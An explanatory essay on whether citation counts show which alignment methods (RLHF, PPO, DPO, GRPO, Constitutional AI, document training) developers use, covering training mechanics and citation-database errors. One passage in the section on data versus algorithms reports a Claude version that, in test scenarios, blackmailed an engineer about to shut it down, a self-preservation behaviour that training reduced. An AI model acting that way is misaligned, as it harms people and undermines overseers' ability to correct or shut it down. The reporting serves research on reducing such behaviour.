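# Do Citation Counts Show Which Alignment Techniques Are Used in Practice?

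## How alignment methods enter a model's training

Alignment techniques are methods for making an AI model act as its developers and users intend, which includes answering honestly and refusing to help with serious harm. Researchers describe many of these methods in papers, and anyone can look up how often those papers are cited. Finding out which methods companies use to train their models is much harder. Are the most cited methods also the ones developers use?

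Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, used RLHF to turn the text predictor GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT. Paper Digest's *Certificate of Recognition* (2026) ranks the paper as the most influential presented at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine learning conference.

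The other method trains a model on documents about the principles it should follow, and on stories about AI systems that behave well. Its main public account is *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026), a blog post from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The post reports that Anthropic has applied the techniques it describes to every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards. Several of those models already existed when the post appeared in May 2026, so citations to it could not have revealed the method while Anthropic was training them. Kutasov and colleagues say that document training adds to reinforcement learning but cannot replace it.

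### From text prediction to example answers

Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. They run the model over an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and adjust its internal numbers (its parameters) so that it gives a higher probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next. All later training that shapes the model's behaviour is called post-training.

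Suppose a tenant asks a model, "My landlord hasn't fixed the heating for three weeks. Can I stop paying rent?" Answer A is "Yes. Your landlord has broken the contract, so you owe nothing until it works." Answer B is "Be careful. In many places a tenant who just stops paying can face eviction. Report the fault in writing and check your local rules first." A model that has only been pretrained might produce either answer. It might also continue with a second tenant's complaint, because one complaint often follows another on a web forum. Ouyang and colleagues point out that predicting the next token of a webpage is a different objective from following an instruction helpfully and safely.

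Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) narrows the gap by training the model to imitate good replies. A person writes a reply, such as answer B, and training raises the probability of each token in it, given the prompt. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, whom the paper calls labelers, to write such replies for InstructGPT, and the resulting dataset covered about 13,000 prompts. After SFT, the model answers the tenant instead of continuing the forum page, and its answers resemble the labelers' replies.

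*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an earlier OpenAI paper, describes a weakness of imitation. The training objective does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from unimportant ones, such as the choice between two synonyms. Changing "can face eviction" to "cannot face eviction" in answer B would make the advice dangerous, while changing "fault" to "problem" would make no difference, but SFT has no built-in way to penalize the first change more than the second. SFT also uses only good examples, so it never shows the model that answer A is worse than answer B.

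### Learning to score answers

In the next stage, developers build a second model, called a reward model, without changing the answering model. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. To train it, developers show people several answers to the same prompt and ask which they prefer. If a labeler prefers answer B to answer A, that pair becomes one training example.

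The reward model turns its two scores, r_B and r_A, into a predicted chance that a person prefers B:

P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_B − r_A))

Training minimizes the loss, −log P, where P is the predicted probability of the labeler's actual choice. Suppose, for illustration, that the reward model gives B a score of 1.5 and A a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that a labeler prefers B is about 73%. The loss is 0.31 if the labeler did prefer B. If the labeler preferred A, it is 1.31, and training adjusts the scores more strongly, in A's favor. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score would not change it. This is why Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores afterwards so that the labelers' own demonstrations averaged zero.

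They also gathered pairs more efficiently by having labelers rank four to nine answers at a time, which gives 6 to 36 pairs from one reading of the prompt.

These scores rest on fairly noisy judgements. The labelers who supplied the training data agreed about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of labelers outside their training group with about 70% accuracy. If the labelers preferred answer A for its confidence, the reward model would learn to score confidence highly, and the next stage would train the assistant to give bad legal advice. Ouyang and colleagues say their procedure aligns GPT-3 with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and do not claim that it captures human values in general.

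### Reinforcement learning with PPO

The answering model then goes through another round of training, this time on prompts without human answers. It writes a reply to each prompt, and the reward model scores it. A reinforcement learning algorithm then makes high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts for this part of InstructGPT's training. The algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) had introduced five years earlier.

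If the model gives the tenant answer A 60% of the time and answer B 40% of the time after SFT, its average score is 0.9, using the scores above. Answer B scores 0.6 above that average and answer A scores 0.4 below it. These differences are called advantages. In practice, another network estimates the expected score. PPO raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one.

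A large step can wreck the model, so PPO clips the incentive to change each token's probability. It compares the token's new probability with its probability before the current round of updates. With a typical setting of 0.2, the objective stops rewarding increases for a good token once the ratio passes 1.2, and decreases for a bad token once it drops below 0.8. If a good token in answer B had a probability of 0.50 at the start of the round, increases beyond 0.60 bring no further reward. The next round starts from wherever this one ended. Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that random behaviour got 0 and the best result got 1. The clipped version averaged 0.82, while the version without clipping or any other restraint averaged −0.39.

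Clipping limits each step but not the total distance a model can travel over thousands of steps, so RLHF adds a second restraint. The reward for an answer is

R = r − β · log(p_new / p_SFT)

where r is the reward model's score, p_new is the probability that the model now gives the answer, p_SFT is the probability that the SFT model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the model has come to give answer B 80% of the time, twice as often as before, and β is 0.1, then B's reward falls from 1.5 to about 1.43. Answer A, now three times rarer, gains about 0.11. The further the model drifts, the less it earns by drifting. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it stops the model from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the outputs close to those on which the reward model trained, since its scores are less trustworthy elsewhere.

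The InstructGPT team judged the whole procedure by labelers' preferences, and by that standard it worked well. Labelers preferred the largest version's answers to those of the equally large GPT-3 85% of the time, and they preferred even the version with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. The reinforcement learning stage made the model worse at some standard language tests, but the team reversed most of the decline by mixing in pretraining updates.

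Developers have since rearranged these parts a good deal, so the three-step recipe is still a good guide to the components but not to any current model's exact training. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces the changes. In 2024, Meta used Llama 3's reward model only to filter answers and did no reinforcement learning on newly generated answers. In 2026, several developers train a set of specialist models and then train one general model to match them.

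### What a research paper can contribute

InstructGPT borrowed from earlier work at nearly every point. It used a reinforcement learning algorithm from Schulman and colleagues, and it followed earlier preference work in collecting human comparisons between answers. It adapted its principles from a framework by Amanda Askell and colleagues, under which a model should be helpful, honest and harmless. Its tests included public datasets such as TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and RealToxicityPrompts, which measures how often a model produces offensive text.

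A paper can shape a model by supplying an algorithm, a kind of data, a set of written principles or a test, and some of these are easier to trace than others. Algorithms and tests usually have a name and a founding paper to cite, but running a test doesn't change the model unless developers act on the result. Principles and data are harder to trace because a developer can write its own version of either and never publish it.

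The choice of data can matter more than the choice of algorithm. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of the public documents behind six families of models, argues that the objectives developers choose and the data they collect affect what alignment achieves far more than the details of the optimization algorithm do. Documents alone can't establish that, but experiments by Kutasov and colleagues give it some support. They started from a version of Claude that misbehaved in 22% of test scenarios offering it a chance to do something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut it down. SFT on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model declined similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the transcripts also included the model's reasoning about its ethics, the same algorithm reduced the rate to about 3%. These results come from one developer studying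 one kind of failure, and they don't show that algorithms never matter, but a search for citations to SFT would miss the change in the transcripts that produced the improvement.

The Anthropic work also starts alignment training before SFT, which InstructGPT did not do. The model first trains on documents and stories that look like pretraining text. For the tenant's question, it would train on essays about why an assistant should warn people of risks, and only later see answer B.

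### From robot backflips to InstructGPT

RLHF predates its use on language models. Researchers had studied learning from human ratings and rankings for years before *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled the idea up to deep neural networks. People watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better one. A reward model learned from their choices, using the same comparison formula that InstructGPT later used. A one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward, from 900 comparisons collected in under an hour. The team used two older reinforcement learning algorithms. The PPO paper came out a month later and involved neither human feedback nor language.

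*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) combined preference learning with PPO and the penalty for drifting, and applied them to GPT-2, a predecessor of GPT-3. Five thousand comparisons were enough to change the style of its writing. Summarization went less well. After 60,000 labels, the models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, perhaps because copied sentences easily look accurate to a hurried labeler. The following year, Stiennon and colleagues used larger models and worked much more closely with their labelers. People preferred their small model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times its size. Ouyang and colleagues then extended the method from summaries to the tasks OpenAI's customers were requesting.

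An author who wants to credit RLHF can therefore reasonably cite the 2017 paper, the 2022 paper or either of the two in between. Ouyang and colleagues themselves cite the 2017 and 2020 papers for it.

### Where "alignment technique" stops

PPO trains a language model to earn whatever reward it is given, and nothing in the algorithm refers to honesty or harm. If the reward model was trained on courteous answers, the language model will learn courtesy. If it was trained on comparisons in which people preferred a refusal to instructions for breaking into a neighbour's flat, the language model will learn to refuse. The same code teaches arithmetic when the reward comes instead from a short program that checks whether the answer to 17 × 24 is 408.

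Real training runs mix these purposes. Lambert and Timbers note that Llama 2 used one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety in the same procedure. In one of Anthropic's experiments, the baseline SFT data consisted mainly of harmless tasks such as maths and coding, with a small share aimed at helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. Even InstructGPT mixed them. Its labelers put helpfulness first when they produced training data, including for requests that might do harm, and prioritized truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation. When prompted to be respectful, the model produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but it showed no significant improvement on tests of bias.

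Surveys define alignment differently. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) includes reinforcement learning for reasoning in the "alignment stage". *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) separates "functional" alignment, which is about doing tasks well, from "normative" alignment, which is about safety and ethics. Chalkidis left the French company Mistral out of his survey because its documents hardly discuss alignment in his sense. He notes that alignment for Mistral's reasoning model, Magistral, extends only to problems with checkable solutions.

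From here on, *alignment technique* means any method intended to make a model act as its developers and users want. This includes general preference-training algorithms: PPO; direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model; and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each answer against others to the same prompt. A narrower definition would exclude PPO, and it is hard to discuss RLHF without it. The general algorithms are labelled separately from methods aimed at safe behaviour in particular, such as Anthropic's document training or Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises answers by written principles. Without that distinction, a robotics paper that cites PPO would count as evidence about how chatbots learn to refuse. Similarly, a developer that runs GRPO only on maths problems has adopted GRPO, but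 that doesn't show how its model will answer other kinds of questions.

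## What a citation count measures and where the databases err

A paper's citation count is the number of other documents that list it as a reference. Researchers usually look it up in one of three free databases: Google Scholar, Semantic Scholar (run by the non-profit Allen Institute for AI) or OpenAlex (a catalogue that anyone can download in full). All three use software to collect documents, read their reference lists and match each reference to a record. They often disagree about the same paper, in one case by a factor of 32. Even a correct count would include both papers that used a method and papers that only mentioned it.

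### Reasons for citing a method

Suppose a university group writes a paper about a chatbot that advises tenants. The group could cite the paper that introduced DPO, a preference-training method, for any of these reasons:

| Reason | Example sentence | Did the authors use DPO? |
|---|---|---|
| Using | "We trained our model with DPO." | Yes |
| Extending | "We add a penalty for overconfident legal advice to DPO's objective." | Almost certainly |
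| Comparing | "Our method beats DPO on 300 tenancy questions." | Usually, as a rival to beat |
| Giving background | "There are several ways to train on preferences, including DPO." | No sign of it |
| Criticising | "DPO can make good answers less likely along with bad ones." | Perhaps, to test it |

Any one of these sentences would add one to DPO's count. Comparisons are hard to classify as use, because some authors copy DPO's score from an earlier paper without running it, and those who do run it will recommend their own method at the end. A critic of DPO may have trained dozens of models with it or none.

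Even "We trained our model with DPO" describes only the university's chatbot. If OpenAI or Google trained a product with DPO and published no paper about it, the DPO paper's citation count would not change.

*Identifying Meaningful Citations* (Valenzuela, Ha and Etzioni, 2015) measured how common some of these reasons are. From the 106,509 citations among 20,527 computational linguistics papers, an expert labelled 465 as related work, comparison, using the work or extending it. Criticism had no label of its own. Using and extending counted as "important" and the other two as "incidental", and only 14.6% of the labelled citations were important. A second expert checked a subset and agreed with the first on whether a citation was important or incidental 93.9% of the time, so people who know a field can make this judgement fairly reliably.

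Other estimates are similar. *What Do Citation Counts Measure?* (2019), a review of research on citations, reports one study that found 10.3% of citations influential and another that found 14.3%. The second study is weak confirmation because it also used 465 citations from the same collection of papers, split the same way between the two groups, and so probably reused the same labels.

People's reasons for citing a paper vary from one paper to the next, so dividing every citation count by seven or ten does not give the number of uses. A convenient piece of software might be cited mostly by papers that use it, while a much-discussed proposal might be cited mostly as background.

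### How Semantic Scholar picks out influential citations

Valenzuela and colleagues used the expert's labels to train a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. It counts how often the citing paper mentions the cited one, in total and by section. It also checks for shared authors, mentions in tables and phrases such as "we used". The counts by section were the most useful single clue, because a mention under "Methods" suggests use rather than the background suggested by one under "Related work".

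Semantic Scholar uses a machine learning model to identify "highly influential citations". According to its help page, *What are Highly Influential Citations?*, the model uses the number of times the citing paper mentions the cited work and the text around each mention. The model needs the citing paper's full text, so a paywalled paper may use a method heavily without adding to the method paper's count of influential citations.

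A paper about tenancy chatbots might mention DPO once, in a list of related work, and the classifier should label that citation incidental. A second paper on the topic might mention DPO six times, four of them under "Methods", and include the words "we used DPO". The classifier should label that citation influential. A third might compare its own method with DPO and mention DPO nine times, in the methods, the results and two tables. The expert's rules treat comparisons as incidental, but repeated mentions under "Methods" look much like use, so the classifier could choose either label.

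Its overall error rate was substantial. At the setting that Valenzuela and colleagues highlight, the classifier found 90% of the important citations, and about 65% of those it flagged really were important. Applied to 1,000 citations of which 146 are important, those rates give:

- 131 important citations correctly flagged, and 15 missed;
- 71 incidental citations flagged by mistake;
- 202 flagged citations in total, about a third of them wrong.

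*An Analysis of the Impact of Gold Open Access Publications* (2024) found that Semantic Scholar labeled somewhat less than 15% of citations as influential for computer science papers, while the calculation above predicts about 20%. The live service may be stricter, or the difference could come from the choice of papers.

### The gap between DPO and Constitutional AI

In spring 2026, Semantic Scholar showed 7,806 citations for the DPO paper and marked 1,751 of them (22%) as influential. The paper that introduced Constitutional AI had 2,673 citations, of which 212 (8%) were marked as influential. The DPO paper therefore had about three times as many citations and about eight times as many influential ones.

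Classifier mistakes of the size seen in the example above would not close the gap if they affected both papers equally, but they could account for all of Constitutional AI's 8%. In that example, the classifier wrongly flagged 71 of 854 incidental citations, or 8.3%. At that rate, 2,673 citations would produce about 222 false flags even if none of the citing papers had used Constitutional AI, and Semantic Scholar showed only 212 flags. The 8% on its own is therefore hardly evidence of any use. The same correction lowers DPO's share from 22% to about 17%. These error rates come from a 2015 prototype tested on linguistics papers, and a stricter live version would produce fewer false flags.

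These errors may not affect both equally. DPO is a common baseline, and papers that compare their methods with it mention it repeatedly, so its count of influential citations probably includes more comparisons misclassified as use.

People who write papers most likely build on DPO more often than on Constitutional AI. DPO needs a dataset of answer pairs and a model to train, which a small research group can manage. Constitutional AI needs a model good enough to criticise its own answers, and then several stages of training. Many authors cite it for the idea. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) cites both papers in one sentence of a short history of reward models, Constitutional AI for the notion of AI feedback and DPO for its use of a model's own probabilities. This mention is ordinary background, but it still adds one citation to each paper's total.

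None of this shows which method developers use more in the models they release. A company that trained all its models with written principles would be a single user of the method, with perhaps a handful of papers, however many people talked to the models. A student project that ran DPO once would add as much to the count as a training run behind a product with a hundred million users.

### Age and the size of the field

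Older papers have had more time to collect citations, and papers don't collect them at a steady rate. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, studied 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022. These papers most often cited work that was two years old, and citations to older work fell off sharply. The paper introducing a 2025 method might therefore be at its citation peak in the same year that one from 2022 is well past its own. Dividing a paper's citation count by its age corrects for the difference in time but not for the uneven rate.

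Age can't explain why DPO has more citations than Constitutional AI, since the Constitutional AI paper came out about five months earlier. But age matters a great deal for Anthropic's document training, which the company didn't describe publicly until May 2026.

A method's citation count also depends on how many people might cite it. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, counted about 45,000 articles on AI safety, broadly defined, between 2018 and 2023. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports that this was about 2% of all AI research, which implies more than two million AI articles. If one AI article in 500 cited a general training algorithm, the algorithm would gain about 4,500 citations. A method of interest only to safety researchers would need citations from one in ten safety articles to match that.

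Papers in a small field can still have high citation counts. The safety articles in ETO's data had 28 citations each on average, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. ETO identified the safety articles with a machine learning model that sometimes included articles on other topics, so both the number of safety articles and the averages are estimates. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared 106,622 conference papers from five AI subfields and found that computer vision had the greatest academic impact. A reinforcement learning algorithm that vision and robotics researchers can use has an advantage in citations over a method for teaching chatbots when to refuse, even if chatbot developers use both equally.

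### Famous authors and large companies

Industry-funded papers are cited more. In the conference papers that Gnewuch and Ruas studied, the median was 86 citations for papers that acknowledged industry funding, 44 for those with only public or non-profit funding, and 10 for those that acknowledged no funding. The averages were higher (304, 171 and 49) because a few papers in each group had very high counts.

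Much of this difference may arise because companies can afford larger experiments and release tools that thousands of researchers cite, such as Meta's machine learning library PyTorch, rather than because of the funder's name. Funding type was a poor predictor of an individual paper's citations. Gnewuch and Ruas report a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations and say that funding accounts for 13.3% of the variance, but the share of variance is the square of the correlation, which is under 2%.

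*Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026), a much smaller study, analysed citations to 1,046 papers from a Brazilian AI conference. Papers written with industry partners had more citations, but the difference vanished when the analysis excluded outliers. The figures of 86 and 44 are less open to this objection because outliers barely move a median. Brazilian papers with a free preprint still had more citations without the outliers, perhaps because more ambitious authors are more likely to post one.

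Average citations also differ widely between companies. *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) compared 23 companies by the citations their papers received in the year of publication and the three years after it. OpenAI's papers averaged 125 citations, DeepMind's 91, Google's 43 and Microsoft's 23, so the term "industry paper" covers more than a fivefold range in average citations.

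The effect of personal fame on citations is harder to isolate. A well-known researcher may be cited more because readers recognise the name, because the work is better, or because a rich company hired them and supplied the computers. Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that companies recruit people who bring established citation networks, but their data don't let them separate the effect of reputation from that of the work.

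Affiliation makes it harder to use citations as evidence of adoption. A large developer's paper tends to collect citations partly because of who published it, and that developer is also more likely than anyone else to train models with the method. Citations and adoption can therefore correlate even if no other company ever adopted the method.

### Communities that cite themselves

Gehrmann's paper is mainly about two groups of researchers who do nearly the same job. One group builds reward models for training, and the other builds evaluation metrics, which also score text but only to measure its quality. Gehrmann took up to 300 papers per field per year from 2021 to 2025 and searched the titles and abstracts of the works they cited for keywords such as "reward" or "metric". Almost 40% of the references in reward-model papers were to other work on rewards and reinforcement learning. Citations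 between the fields made up less than 10%. Keywords identify a paper's field only roughly, but the pattern was stable from year to year.

The separation led reward-model researchers to overlook a useful tool from the neighboring field. A recent benchmark for reward models included a hard test of translation quality, and its creators concluded that the task called for more sophisticated methods. They had not tested CometKiwi, a three-year-old metric with 550 million parameters. Gehrmann did, and found that it agreed with human raters 86% of the time on translations from English into Chinese, compared with 80% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. It did worse than GPT-4o on translations into English. Counting citations in reward-model papers would not have shown that CometKiwi worked.

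Research on AI's risks is similarly divided between safety and ethics. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers from 12 conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors from the same field. They studied co-authorship because they considered citation data noisy, so their figure is only indirect evidence about who cites whom.

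Gnewuch and Ruas measured citations, and their result is weaker than their title suggests. Industry-funded papers cited other industry-funded papers about two percentage points more than the average paper did. The other two groups had a stronger tendency to cite papers from their own group.

A closed research community can distort a training method's citation count in either direction. If hundreds of groups publish variations on preference training, each new paper cites the earlier ones, and their counts rise even if nobody new outside the community uses the methods. A method from a neighbouring field that solves the same problem gets none of these citations.

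### Methods too familiar to cite

Success can also reduce a method's citations. When everybody in a field knows a technique, authors name it without a reference, or don't mention it at all. Sociologists of science call this "obliteration by incorporation". It may well have happened to SFT, a standard step in post-training with no obvious founding paper. A developer who writes "we first fine-tuned the model on example answers" may see no reason to cite anyone.

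Cottier and colleagues ran into the problem when they listed innovations used in large language models. They left out weight decay, a standard way to stop a model from relying on extreme parameter values, because it could date back to a 1943 mathematics paper. They also left out restarting a run from an earlier save when training becomes unstable. The developers of Google's PaLM reported doing this, and Cottier and colleagues suspected that many others did it without saying so.

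Software can't easily recover the missing credit. Valenzuela and colleagues tried to detect where authors named an algorithm, such as the "averaged perceptron", without a formal citation. A classifier that used only these mentions did about as well as random guessing.

The undercount grows as a method becomes standard, so a falling citation rate may mean that researchers have abandoned the method or that they no longer think it needs a source.

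### The 2023 audit of OpenAlex

The discussion so far has assumed that the databases are accurate. Cottier and colleagues took their publication data from OpenAlex and checked it unusually carefully. The appendix to their paper is an informative account of what can go wrong, though it is now dated.

On 31 October 2023 they also looked up 42,255 of their papers in Semantic Scholar. Semantic Scholar's counts were on average 1.9 times OpenAlex's, leaving out papers with no citations in OpenAlex. The median was 1.4, so a minority of papers with large gaps pulled the average up. The ratio was 4.2 for OpenAI and 3.6 for DeepMind, but only 1.6 for IBM. Switching from OpenAlex to Semantic Scholar would therefore make OpenAI's papers look more than twice as popular relative to IBM's.

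Cottier and colleagues could not say which database was right. OpenAlex had lost one of its main sources, Microsoft Academic Graph, in May 2021. Semantic Scholar might have found more genuine citations or counted the same citation several times. They kept OpenAlex's numbers because correcting for the gaps would not have changed their main conclusions about companies. A ranking of a dozen individual methods has much less room for error.

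About 14% of the works in the initial list had the same title as another record, often because a paper had appeared in more than one place. The team kept the most-cited copy and deleted the rest, which prevented double counting but discarded any citations that belonged only to a deleted copy.

The worst errors concerned OpenAI. OpenAlex labelled 81 works as OpenAI's, while a search for the company's name in the authors' affiliations found 236. The record for the GPT-3 paper did not mention OpenAI. OpenAlex also wrongly credited the company with the paper on AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, three years before OpenAI existed. A journal reprinted the paper in 2017, when one of its authors, Ilya Sutskever, was working at OpenAI. The reprint had 18,199 citations. OpenAlex had swapped two authors' affiliations, placing Sutskever at Google and Geoffrey Hinton at OpenAI.

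Cottier and colleagues removed the reprint and added 82 missing works by hand. The additions raised OpenAI's citation total from about 13,000 to 20,000 but lowered its yearly citations per author from 163 to 96, because they brought in more authors.

### What newer checks have found

OpenAlex has since switched to a rebuilt system called Walden, in November 2025. OpenAlex (2025) announced better reference data and 190 million additional works. In *Walden*, Haupka (2026) compared the database before and after the switch, for publications from 2018 to 2024. References in journal articles from the engineering publisher IEEE rose by 15%. But the number of records filed under conferences fell by 42%, from 1.33 million to 0.77 million, while records filed under repositories, which include preprint servers, rose more than sixfold. Some conference papers may have moved to another category. AI researchers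 publish mostly at conferences, so a study that selected conference papers in OpenAlex could still get quite different results in September 2025 and February 2026.

*The Science Data Lake* (Wilinski, 2026) compared Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex citation counts for 121 million papers from all fields. The correlation was 0.76, where 1 would mean that the two sets of counts rose and fell in perfect proportion. The average difference was only about four citations, partly because most papers have few citations. One paper had 257,887 citations in Semantic Scholar and none in OpenAlex. This overall agreement is much more reassuring for a study of thousands of papers than for a comparison of two.

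Semantic Scholar also has gaps, but their extent depends on how one searches. *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (2025) took 60,406 titles from the official programmes of seven AI conferences and found 99.3% of them in Semantic Scholar. *MasterSet* (2026) instead searched Semantic Scholar for every paper from four conferences, year by year, and found missing and spurious entries at every conference in every year. These results can both be true because a database can contain nearly every paper and still list many under the wrong conference. Looking up one named method is therefore more reliable than searching by conference, provided that all the paper's citations are on one record.

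When databases disagree, the better-known one may be wrong. *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications* (2026) checked some disputed records against the published articles and found mistakes in both OpenAlex and Scopus, a commercial database.

### Split records and recent papers

A paper's citations are often split across more than one record because AI authors usually post a preprint and publish a conference version later. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) found that about 80% of the papers from three leading conferences between 2022 and 2024 also had a version on the preprint server arXiv. If 3,000 papers cite the preprint and 1,000 others cite the conference version, a database that combines the records will show 4,000 citations, while one that keeps them separate will show 3,000 or 1,000, depending on which record the reader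 opens.

Citation counts for the same paper can differ greatly between databases. *Attention Is All You Need* introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Li and colleagues report 206,819 citations for it in Google Scholar and 6,466 in OpenAlex, and they attribute the difference to separate records for its versions. Readers already know that the transformer is widely used, but if they saw a similarly low count for a less familiar alignment method, they might well conclude that it was a minor technique.

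Google Scholar's counts are also imperfect. *Eleven Years of BRACIS* relied on them and warns that they change over time and even between queries. *IdeaTaste* (2026) found that every index it tried lagged behind on new preprints. A new method's citations can therefore be undercounted, since its own record and those of the papers that cite it may both arrive late.

### Missing sources and misplaced credit

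Developers describe some alignment techniques only in blog posts or in system cards, which are their accounts of a model's safety tests and safeguards. *OpenAlex* (2025), a review of the OpenAlex database, reports that the database discards references to documents it has not indexed. If it has not indexed a blog post or system card, it therefore counts neither the citations to that document nor the citations in it, even though a developer's own account of its model is better evidence of use than most journal articles.

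People who compile their own lists face the same difficulty. In *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (2020), Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel presented a database of research on the safety of very powerful AI, built partly to help donors judge the organisations that produced it. They included some blog posts in the database but left them out of the analysis because their coverage of blog posts was too haphazard. They also warned that citations measure, at best, how much discussion a paper has received.

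Fabricated references are a newer source of error. Language models sometimes generate plausible but false references, and careless authors leave them in. A wholly invented title adds to no real paper's count, though a database may create an empty record for it. A reference with a real title and the wrong authors can match the real paper and give it a citation from someone who never read it. Models are more likely to reproduce famous titles, so these false citations probably favour papers that already have many. The effect is likely to be small for a method with thousands of citations.

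Genuine references can also credit the wrong paper. Cottier and colleagues tried to trace pre-normalization, a change to the transformer that makes training more stable. The earliest use they found was in a 2018 paper by Alexei Baevski and Michael Auli. Megatron-LM's developers, who used the technique in a large model, instead cited the GPT-2 and BERT papers, but Cottier and colleagues found no explicit mention of it in the BERT paper.

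GRPO has a related problem, because the paper that introduced it also covers other work. The Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*, a 2024 paper mainly about a model for solving mathematical problems. The paper also describes how the team collected mathematical text from the web. Someone who cites it may have trained a model with GRPO, tested the maths model or borrowed the data collection method, and the citation count doesn't distinguish between them. Even Semantic Scholar's "influential" label wouldn't help much, because all three can be real uses of the paper. Counting the uses of GRPO requires reading the sentences around the citations and finding the developers who used it without citing the paper.

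## What counts as adoption and where it can be seen

Which developers use GRPO depends on what counts as using it. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software, maintains public code for training with GRPO. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with it. Another company might have tried it for a week and gone back to its old algorithm. Of these examples, only DeepSeek used GRPO to train a model that outsiders can run.

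### Five levels of adoption

The table goes roughly from weak to strong evidence. An ablation (last row) is an experiment in which researchers remove or replace one part of a training procedure and check whether the model gets worse.

| Level | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Coded in a library | Someone has published working code for the method | Whether anyone runs the code |
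| Used in an open research model | A team trained a model with the method and published the model | Whether any product depends on it |
| Named in a report on a released model | The developer states that it trained the model with the method | How much the method contributed |
| Used by several developers | Separate organisations each report using it | Whether they all ran the same procedure |
| Shown by an ablation to matter | The model got worse without the method | Whether the same would happen in another model |

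DPO does well on this scale. Hugging Face's post-training library includes a DPO trainer, and according to its project page, *TRL*, DPO was part of Llama 3's post-training. Chalkidis also found DPO in Alibaba's report on Qwen 2. For Mistral's Mixtral chat model, he quotes a single sentence reporting training with DPO on pairs of answers, which is enough to establish adoption but reveals almost nothing about the data.

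A method need not pass through these levels in order. Anthropic uses document training in production models and has published experiments on what it contributes, but a search of public code would miss it. Hugging Face's library has no dedicated trainer for the method, which hardly needs one because the new part is the documents, and ordinary training code can process them.

From here on, *adoption* means that a developer used a technique to train a released model, as in the table's third row. Weaker kinds of use are labelled as such. *Own-lab adoption* means adoption by the organisation that published the technique. It is weaker evidence that the technique suits other developers, because the organisation already has the code, the data and the staff who know how to make it work.

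Counting developers measures adoption better than counting models. Google makes two of the six model families in Chalkidis's survey, Gemini and Gemma, and gives much the same description of how it trained the reward function for each. Treating them as two independent adopters would count one company's decision twice.

### Modified methods

Developers often change a published algorithm before they use it. Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, a guide to reproducing published methods with its TRL library, lists several successors to GRPO, including group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), as different settings of a single GRPO trainer.

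Like PPO, GRPO clips each token's probability ratio separately. GSPO instead computes one ratio for the whole answer, the geometric mean of the token ratios. Suppose a good answer has three tokens, with ratios of 1.3, 1.0 and 0.8. With a limit of 1.2, GRPO stops raising the first token's probability but still raises the other two. GSPO's ratio is the cube root of 1.3 × 1.0 × 0.8, or about 1.013. This is above the GSPO paper's much tighter limit of 1.0004, so GSPO stops raising the probability of the whole answer.

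That is a substantial change to the algorithm, but it sometimes has no effect. If a developer updates the model only once on each batch of answers, the new and old probabilities are still equal when the update is made. Every ratio is then 1, which makes GSPO mathematically equivalent to GRPO. Hugging Face warns users about this. A developer could therefore truthfully report using GSPO even though GRPO would have trained the model in the same way.

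If a new method keeps the defining step of an older one, it is reasonable to credit the older method and record the modification. GSPO keeps GRPO's defining step, which is comparing answers to the same prompt, so training a model with GSPO counts as adopting a modified GRPO.

The rule is less helpful one step further back, in deciding whether GRPO counts as PPO. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping, and Hugging Face describes it as "PPO-style" optimization. If GRPO is a modified PPO, every developer that trained with GRPO has adopted PPO, and PPO's position improves greatly. Either choice is reasonable, but counting the two separately is more useful for a comparison with citations because each has its own paper and citation count. Separate counting does understate how much PPO's ideas are still used.

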